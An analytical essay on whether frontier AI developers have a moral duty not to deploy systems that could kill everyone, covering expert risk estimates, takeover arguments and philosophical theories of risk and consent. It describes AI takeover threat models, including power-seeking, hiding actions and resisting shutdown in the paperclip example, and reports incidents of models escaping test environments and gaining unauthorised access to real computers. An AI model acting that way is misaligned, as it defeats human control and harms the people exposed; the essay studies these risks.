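# Should AI developers be obliged not to deploy systems that could kill everyone, and how might states intervene?

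## What is the proposed duty, and how large do experts think the risk is?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some leaders and many employees of these companies believe the systems they are building could one day kill everyone. In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it. Both companies have kept building stronger models since. This raises the question of whether a developer has a moral duty to hold back a system that could kill everyone, and whether a state may step in if the developer does not.

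Under the proposed duty, a frontier developer must not deploy an AI system, publicly or inside its own company, if the system carries a significant risk of killing everyone.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, came close to this wording in March 2026. He told Canada's House of Commons that it is "not acceptable to deploy dangerous models" that people could turn against humanity or that could escape human control, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His version is broader, since it also covers dangers short of extinction.

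### The terms of the duty

The duty applies only to frontier developers, because the argument for extinction risk depends on systems far more capable than people, and a small firm that adapts last year's model does not build such a system. The companies that count as frontier developers will change as the technology advances. The duty does not cover a bank or ministry that only uses a frontier model, although a broader rule might.

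"Everyone" here means every living human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how such a catastrophe might happen, defines extinction as a state in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An AI disaster that killed half of humanity would therefore not breach this duty, though it would breach others. This narrow meaning matters when reading the risk estimates, because most of them concern something broader than the death of everyone.

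"Significant" has to exclude risks that are real but negligible. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that AI companies have an obligation to show restraint, but concedes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A ban on any risk at all would forbid everything. There is a separate dispute over where to draw the line and who must show which side of it a system falls on.

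The duty also depends on what the developer could know at the time. Häggström recalls the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work highly desirable, and the test went ahead anyway. The atmosphere could not in fact have ignited, but nobody knew that for certain then, and the harmless outcome does not settle whether running the test was permissible.

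### Training, internal use and release

After training a model, a company's staff test it and may use it on the company's own projects before anyone outside the company can use it. On 15 July 2026, only Anthropic could use its most capable model, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's risk report. The first threat Anthropic analyses in that report is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions.

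A rule that covered only public release would miss incidents that happen during testing. CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment when its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and misconfigured test environments contributed to the incidents.

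These cases also complicate the wording of the duty. A test is not quite a deployment, and a duty that forbade testing would leave the developer with no way to find out whether a system is dangerous. One could treat any run in which the model can reach real systems as internal deployment and exempt tests in sealed environments, but the July break-ins show that those environments can fail. Or one could extend the duty to training, because nobody should create a system that nobody can safely test. The developer would then have to rely on a forecast, since no one can measure a model before it exists. The duty as worded covers only public and internal deployment, and a halt to training would be a stronger demand.

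### How an AI system could kill everyone

The basic argument, as Häggström presents it, starts from the possibility that people could build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. Evolution is unlikely to have brought humans anywhere near the limit of intelligence, and thinking is information processing that does not need a biological brain. Such a machine may arrive fairly soon, though Häggström regards this claim as much more open to debate. Unless its developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what humans intend, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

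According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go together with almost any level of intelligence, so high intelligence would not correct bad goals. A second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why such goals are dangerous. Whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on and has more resources. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI tasked with making paper clips. The AI draws resources away from every other activity, and when people try to stop it, it comes to treat them as a threat, not out of malice but because a shutdown would mean fewer paper clips.

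Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Paul Christiano co-invented the version of this technique that uses human feedback and made ChatGPT possible. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns that such training could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that happened to go along with high scores. He thinks recent incidents suggest that this risk is more than theoretical.

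An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. People live all over the planet, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. Some additional mechanism would have to eliminate all the survivors. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer who believes the risk is real, names engineered viruses as one possibility, among what International Business Times Australia quotes him as calling "countless other ways". People might also die because they could no longer keep their environment habitable, as Christiano suggested in lectures published by 80,000 Hours as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). The case for a duty about everyone's death depends heavily on this step from takeover to extinction, for which evidence is hardest to get.

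### What surveys of researchers have found

The best-known survey, now a few years old, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one version of the question, 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which was much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these figures and the exact wording of the question. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents to a related question saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction,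 if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Critics have wondered how much the answers depend on the phrasing. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, 5% in most cases and 10% in one.

In September 2026 the same organisation published a newer round, with answers from December 2024. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About half the researchers (51%) gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least 25%. Only a tenth of the 19,874 invitations received a reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, which would have raised the estimates. The organisers also suspect that the sample contains too few people from frontier companies, which could have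 lowered them. Concern at those companies tends to rise with seniority, according to Samuel Marks, an Anthropic safety researcher quoted by Common Dreams.

Such answers are only rough estimates. Respondents to the newer survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, though the two outcomes sound similar. Portfolio notes that the organisers could not fully explain the gap.

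Two smaller surveys from 2026 need care for a different reason, which is that the harms they cover could fall far short of killing everyone. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The paper counts harm as catastrophic if, for instance, it kills more than a million people, or about one person in eight thousand. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. But "a major risk to humanity" is too vague to show how many of them had extinction in mind.

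### Estimates by individuals

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 9 September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, CBS News reported. This is one of the few prominent estimates that refer to literal extinction. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* makes clear that it is a personal estimate, not the company's. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside Hinton's remark to the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate.

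Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). This event is vaguer than extinction, so his range is not an estimate of extinction risk, although people often cite it as one.

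In September 2026, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. On 9 November, in Toronto, Christiano warned more starkly of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and no human, including the US president, could stop them. 80,000 Hours records Christiano putting the chance at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is consistent with the 15% estimate, which already allowed for how people might respond. But Christiano had become more worried between September and November. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano's probability of a sustained acceleration of AI progress had risen from one half to about two thirds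 in two months, based on data that inspired little confidence.

All these figures are judgements. Christiano told the Toronto audience that there is no quantitative model and no comparable set of past cases, and Hinton said of the 10% that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The figures are still evidence of how seriously well-informed people take the danger, and it is hard to call a risk obviously negligible when so many of them put it in double digits. But the estimates are not independent, because these researchers know one another and have read the same arguments. Infobae also reports a point made by the technology site Gizmodo, that some AI safety organisations raise funds and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to look no further than that.

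Turning an estimate of takeover into one of extinction takes some arithmetic. Write T for a takeover and E for the death of everyone. Then

P(E) = P(T) × P(E given T) + P(no T) × P(E given no T).

If the first factor were Christiano's 15% and a takeover had a 50% chance of killing everyone, takeover would contribute 7.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If that chance were 10%, it would contribute 1.5 points. The last term covers cases such as people using AI to design a pathogen that kills all humans. Christiano writes that most people could die, which is different from everyone dying. Loss of control may also be temporary, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by how many people they affect and how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

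### The case that the risk is small

Many experts think AI will take over a large share of human work without ending or remaking civilisation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the replacement doctrine. A well-known example is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. In their view, such technologies change society a great deal but take decades to do so, because organisations adopt them slowly. People keep control throughout.

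However, a developer can use a model for its own AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating that research, companies could make more progress in algorithms than in nearly a decade before, but describes the evidence for such a feedback loop as very uncertain.

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in the magazine Persuasion, disputes the premises of the extinction argument. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height, so talk of machines passing the human level means little. It adds that programs have long helped to write programs, that almost every process of improvement levels off, and that machines will not spontaneously develop goals of their own.

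The first objection fails because the extinction argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. In an essay quoted by CBS News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities to become very dangerous. Progress very likely levels off somewhere, but it may do so far above human level, and *The Problem*, a short statement of the extinction view, rests on the claim that there is no ceiling at human level. As for goals, Brookings agrees that AI models do nothing unless people tell them to, but still regards alignment as a major unsolved problem, since developers can specify a task wrongly and a system can form harmful subgoals while completing it.

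Brookings was sceptical in July 2025 because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That argument now looks weaker. Christiano reports that OpenAI now predicts AI might be able to fully automate the company's research within 18 months. Infobae, citing Christiano's second lecture, reports that AI systems' scores on a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year.

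Klainerman is harder to answer because he wrote in October 2026, knowing of the recent run of AI mathematics, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. He grants that existing systems improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but they do so under human direction, and a process that sustains its own improvement is radically different. Biologists, similarly, can make many components of a cell but are still far from assembling a living one. An AI that optimises within a given framework also has no evident way to reach a new one, as physicists did when they moved from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. This is a good reason to doubt a runaway explosion of intelligence, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because a system might be able to overpower people by mastering existing biology and computer security, without any new physics.

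None of these sceptics has to reject the duty. It applies only if a system's risk is significant, so a person can accept it and still hold that no system, now or in the foreseeable future, meets that condition. Brookings comes close to this position. It calls developing generally intelligent or superintelligent systems "extremely risky" until there is progress on alignment, but argues that such systems are remote. The Persuasion article favours having independent experts test and approve the more powerful models. Hubinger, at the other end of the range from the sceptics, has said that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express; the estimates above 10% are about systems that do not exist yet. Someone with his views could therefore also accept the duty and see no breach in releasing current models.

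## Why might it be wrong to risk everyone's life?

People expose one another to risks every day, for example by driving cars or heating houses with coal, and this is usually not wrong. Supporters of the duty therefore have to explain how an extinction risk differs from ordinary risks. Häggström begins with a small case that anyone can judge.

### The taxi and the bridge

A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, so any sane passenger would decline.

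Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Both want something harmless or useful, and in both cases the worst outcome is far worse than the intended one is good. But the passenger knows the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Far more is also at stake with the model, which might do a great deal of good but might also kill eight billion people. And the driver asks for permission, while Altman had asked few or none of those eight billion people.

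In Häggström's view, each of these differences makes Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. This is clearly true of permission but less clearly true of the other differences. If nobody knows the probability, it may be well below 1%, though a developer with so much to lose has good reason not to assume so. Larger stakes also include larger benefits. A patient may sensibly accept an operation with a 1% chance of death if it would cure a serious illness, and an AI system that could cure many illnesses offers people more than five minutes. The taxi case shows that a trivial gain does not justify a 1% risk of death, but an argument about AI also has to cover gains that are not trivial.

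### The first nuclear test

The only striking precedent Häggström finds for a decision to risk everything on the planet is the 1945 Trinity nuclear test, described earlier. The three physicists who studied whether the atmosphere might ignite ended their report by attributing their remaining doubt to "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström notices a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model after judging that it probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but adding that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

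The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists. The last sentence of their report shows that some doubt remained, but the report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so it doesn't show that the project's leaders ignored a warning. The physicists had also calculated that heated air would radiate energy away faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, recalled in 1991 that the work of Emil Konopinski, one of the three, had "put the question really at rest", according to an interview transcript quoted by undefined314, a Physics Forums user. But AI developers have no comparable calculation, which makes the precedent worse for them.

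Even a good calculation can give the wrong answer. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and caused deaths, though their number is disputed. Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about lithium and not about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

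In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) explains why a harmless outcome like Trinity's cannot justify a gamble. He imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it once, despite a 50% chance that it will collapse. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would conclude that she made the right decision. If only outcomes determined what was right, ethics could not guide anybody, because people have to choose before they know the outcome. So if it is wrong to endanger everyone, taking the risk is wrong even if everyone survives.

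### Expected deaths

The simplest argument multiplies the number of people who might die by the probability that they will.

1. Deploying a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people causes 8,000 deaths in expectation (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001).
2. It is wrong to cause thousands of deaths in expectation unless the expected benefits are large enough to outweigh them.
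3. The benefits of releasing one more AI model are not that large.
4. Therefore it is wrong to deploy the system.

A 1% risk of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% risk to 800 million. A developer who expects enormous benefits will reject the claim that the benefits don't outweigh these deaths, which is a separate dispute. But many philosophers also object to judging such a risk by multiplying its probability by the number of people who would die.

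One objection is that when people multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes, the stakes can outweigh every other consideration. Blaise Pascal reasoned this way in the seventeenth century when he argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In a story known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However unlikely the mugger is to pay, some reward would be large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Decision theorists disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Häggström therefore gives the figure of 8,000 deaths very serious weight but refuses to call a one-in-a-million risk forbidden on that basis alone.

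Hansson's objection is about events that happen only once. Suppose a region would have 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts were compulsory and 400 if they were optional. These are averages over many accidents, so making belts compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. By contrast, a 0.001 chance that 50 people die has an expected 0.05 deaths, and a 0.1 chance that one person dies has an expected 0.1, but nobody can know which choice will actually lead to fewer deaths. If a society makes many such decisions, the luck evens out, but Hansson points out that this cannot happen with something like a nuclear war. Extinction is the extreme case, because it leaves no further decisions over which luck could even out.

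Neither objection helps a developer much. Pascal's problem arises with tiny probabilities, and several of the researchers quoted earlier put the risk at 10% or more. The chance of being shot in Russian roulette is about 17%, and nobody thinks that is too small to count. People who reject multiplying probability by deaths for rare disasters may want to be more careful about them, not less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of choosing between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. Minimising expected deaths means choosing the danger to fifty, which comes to 0.0005 deaths rather than 0.001. Someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters would choose the danger to one, which seems reasonable too. They would also find extinction risk even less acceptable than the expected number of deaths suggests.

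A more basic difficulty is that a total of harms and benefits does not show who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix, and he would have a 90% chance of dying. If the managers release the gas outdoors instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths, but a rational manager might refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights. When people only add up harms and benefits, a large enough gain for one person can always outweigh a danger to another. Gains to a company's customers could then justify a risk to people who never buy anything from it.

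### Rights and a fair exchange of risks

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight probability of violating someone's right itself violates that right. If it does, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Otherwise, the right must lapse below some probability, and theories of rights offer no obvious way to choose that threshold. Nozick noted that under these theories, stealing even a penny violates a right. Since they have no minimum size for a harm, it is hard to see how they could have a minimum probability.

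Hansson's solution starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He then improves on simpler answers to work out when they do.

- If a greater benefit to anybody could override the right, one person could endanger another purely for profit.
- If only a greater benefit to the exposed person could override it, a pedestrian could stop all the traffic in Stockholm, since strangers' journeys do nothing for her.
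- If people may trade the same risk, each driver can accept the danger from other drivers in return for being allowed to drive. But they still could not trade different risks. One person may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while benefiting from another factory that pollutes somebody else's neighbourhood.
- If a whole social system of risk-taking only has to benefit everyone it exposes, such trades become possible. But so does a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

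Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The following argument applies this criterion to AI.

1. People have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death by others, except within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.
2. Building AI that could kill everyone is not part of such a system today.
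3. Therefore a developer who deploys such AI violates the rights of the people it exposes.

A developer could answer that AI is part of such a system. People all over the world can use AI, and everyone would gain from new medicines. The developer's staff and their families would also die in an extinction, unlike the protected upper class in Hansson's example.

These are fair points, but the benefits are much less equal than the danger. A farmer who never uses AI would face the same risk of death as the company's largest shareholder and receive a far smaller share of the gains. Drivers endanger each other, but nothing the farmer does exposes the company to a comparable risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often regard compensation as a necessary part of what justifies a risky practice. Compensation could not correct this imbalance after an extinction,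 because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

A company could in principle pay in advance by sharing its gains with everyone it puts at risk. If the risk were small enough and the gains large enough that every person came out ahead, the deployment might meet Hansson's criterion, so the argument does not establish an absolute ban. Hansson also presents the criterion as preliminary, and it leaves open how equal the shares have to be. But it does require a developer to justify the danger to each person, such as the farmer, rather than only show that the total benefits exceed the total risk.

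### Justifying a risk to each person

According to T. M. Scanlon, the best-known defender of contractualism, an action is right only if one can justify it to every person, which means that it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) shows how this differs from adding up harms, with the example of a rescuer who can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann however many people would have headaches, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as hers. By the same reasoning, small conveniences for billions of AI users could never justify one person's death.

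Comparing people's complaints is straightforward when everyone knows who will die. For risks, contractualists disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after the outcome is known. Rüger explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

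Judging *ex post* means judging a choice by its outcome. With the risky vaccine, about a thousand children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. That child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so on this view the safe vaccine is the right choice.

Frick instead judges *ex ante*, before anyone knows who the unlucky children are, and reduces each complaint in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The safe vaccine is worth 8 to her, and the risky one is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The same is true of every child, so one can tell each of them that the risky vaccine was in her best interest.

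*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that judging ex post makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policies create, while judging ex ante makes it hard to see how contractualism still differs from adding up costs and benefits.

Rüger presses the objection to Frick's method with a story about a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement would reduce the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If everybody can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist must spare her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage then has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so a shot at that box leaves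 each with an expected value of about 9.62, against 9.52 for shots at the other 25, and Frick's method allows the killing. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make that difference, and recommends an amended form of judging ex post. Scanlon originally judged ex post too, but has since changed his position and credits Frick's work.

Extinction fits neither method neatly. With a million separate risks, some child will almost certainly die, but an AI system that might kill everyone poses a single shared risk. If that risk is 5%, the system will most likely kill nobody, and then nobody has a complaint about a death. Judging ex post gives a clear answer only if possible deaths count as much as certain ones, however unlikely they are, and that would forbid far too much.

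Judging ex ante is easier to apply. A healthy young person who faces a 5% chance of losing the rest of her life has a far stronger complaint than anyone who has to wait for a better chatbot. But if the system has a good chance of finding a cure in time, a patient with a fatal disease has a complaint against delay that could be even stronger. So contractualism gives a firm reason not to endanger everyone for profit or convenience, however many people would enjoy the product, but it does not settle what to do when lives are at stake on both sides.

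Another proposal, from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to weaken complaints according to the objective risk, not the decision-maker's ignorance. This could matter a great deal for AI, because if a finished model already has dangerous goals, the developer's uncertainty about them is mere ignorance and might hardly weaken the complaints of the people the model would kill. However, Rüger doubts whether objective probabilities exist at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

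### Consent

The passenger in the taxi can say no. Many people's first objection to AI developers is that nobody else had the same chance.

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their informed consent.
2. AI developers have not obtained the informed consent of the people they would expose.
3. Therefore it is wrong for them to deploy a system that could kill everyone.

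The idea of informed consent comes from medicine, where a patient who refuses an operation does not stop anyone else from having one. But when a technology affects everyone, one person's refusal would decide the matter for all. Hansson observes that if everybody had to agree to every risk, each resident of a town could forbid all the others to drive and each neighbour could forbid coal heating, resulting in a "society of stalemates". When every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, a general right to refuse cannot determine which option to choose.

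Häggström takes this problem seriously. He draws on a 2006 article in which Hansson argues that the medical idea of informed consent does not transfer to large engineering projects. If every affected person had a veto, the technological progress that has made societies rich would stop. With anything less than a veto, some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

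A veto for each person looks too strong even if it applies only to projects that might kill everyone. There are very few of these, so ordinary life could go on. But one stubborn person could block a project that made extinction less likely overall, such as an asteroid deflection with a small chance of going wrong.

The closest comparison is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. Wong argues in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that it would significantly affect everyone on Earth, and future generations too, because the climate is a background condition of human life. Of the three kinds of consent Wong discusses, explicit consent is the most direct, but it is practically impossible to get from everyone and strictly impossible to get from people not yet born. The science is so uncertain that even people willing to consent could hardly be well informed,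 and for some methods nobody could opt out. All of this applies at least as much to AI that could kill everyone.

Implied consent is consent that others infer from what people do or fail to do. Using a chatbot shows only that a person finds it useful. A company could not convincingly claim that its users have accepted the risks of the technology, because they would face the same risk of extinction if they stopped using it.

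Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi, who had used the same device earlier, thought they would choose the society with the highest expected well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry considers the device of little use for real risks, because people know who they are. The device would also leave the dispute about AI unsettled, because someone who follows Rawls in fearing the worst outcome will expect people to refuse the gamble, while someone who follows Harsanyi will first want to know the probabilities and benefits.

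Häggström's own remedy is collective consent, which a whole population gives through a legitimate procedure. He thinks the leading companies should not proceed without it, both because of the risk of extinction and because their plans, even if they succeed, are likely to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Such consent would require democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue, and voters who understood it. Häggström wrote in 2025 that neither existed. Opinion polls are a poor substitute, since nobody is bound by the answers.

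Collective consent avoids the stalemate but has its own problems. An election in the United States, where the leading companies are, would exclude the rest of the world's population, who would die as well. Within a country, the outvoted minority would face the same risk as the majority that chose it. Wong notes that philosophers still disagree about what could justify treating a group's consent as binding on its members, and cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery. The objection from rights might therefore still apply even if a vote gave a company permission to proceed.

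Some philosophers think consent can matter less in an emergency. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) reject critics' claim that solar geoengineering must never proceed without the consent of states and their citizens, arguing that consent can be overridden. But geoengineering responds to climate change, a danger that already exists. A developer could use this argument only by showing that people need the AI system to avert a comparable danger, and wanting better products or a larger market share would not qualify.

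The argument from consent therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it first seemed to, which is that developers need a legitimate public decision but not every person's consent. If they go ahead without such a decision, they take for themselves a choice that belongs to everyone.

### What extinction adds to eight billion deaths

Some philosophers think the main reason to fear extinction is the loss of future generations, which the arguments above do not cover. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would leave about 80 million survivors, who might rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. Parfit concluded that the step from 99% to 100% is a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%.

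Nick Bostrom estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could still live on Earth. Counting only people alive today, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives. If those future lives count too, the expected loss is 10 billion, more than the world's present population. Other philosophers point to different losses, such as science and art left unfinished, or the disappearance of what may be the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong.

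Others reject the idea of a further loss. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway matter morally, because someone who never exists cannot miss out on anything. If everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out peacefully, a supporter of this view might see nothing bad in it, whereas Parfit's argument implies that it would be a disaster. A third group believes the world would be better without people, because there would be no human suffering or because nature would recover. But most of them want humanity to end by choice and oppose killing anyone.

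People who disagree this deeply about an empty world can still agree about an AI system that kills everyone. It would cut short eight billion lives, and if people saw it coming, they would also know that nothing they cared about would outlast them. Those harms are enough to make it wrong under every argument above. Häggström has some sympathy with the longer view but now considers it an impractical detour. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when the people alive today might be dead by 2030.

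Appealing to the distant future also creates problems. Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies or as computer simulations, are so enormous that even a risk of one in 10³⁰ would come to trillions of expected deaths or more. This brings back Pascal's problem, and even crossing the street starts to look unacceptable. Defenders of deployment can also reply that if what matters is that intelligent life continues and flourishes, an AI that replaced humans might do that in their place. But this gives the people it would replace no reason to accept their own deaths.

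## How much risk is too much, and who has to prove it?

No developer can reduce the risk from a new model to zero, so the duty not to deploy needs a risk threshold above which nobody may deploy a system. Proposed thresholds range from 2% to one in a billion.

### Proposed limits

The most permissive figure comes from *Should GPT exist?* (2023), a blog post the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote while working at OpenAI. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what preceded the Big Bang. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström reads the number more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk.

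Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept, once, for something he values very highly. That makes it a poor limit for everyone else. Someone content not to know what preceded the Big Bang would face the same chance of death and get much less in return.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk is acceptable instead of leaving it to personal taste. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In its model, a benevolent planner weighs the economic growth that AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone as soon as it takes over. The planner would accept this one-off gamble only if that chance were below 0.28%.

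Regulators of dangerous industries set far lower limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may occur at most once in a billion flight hours (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). That is once in 114,155 years of continuous flying (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025). British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

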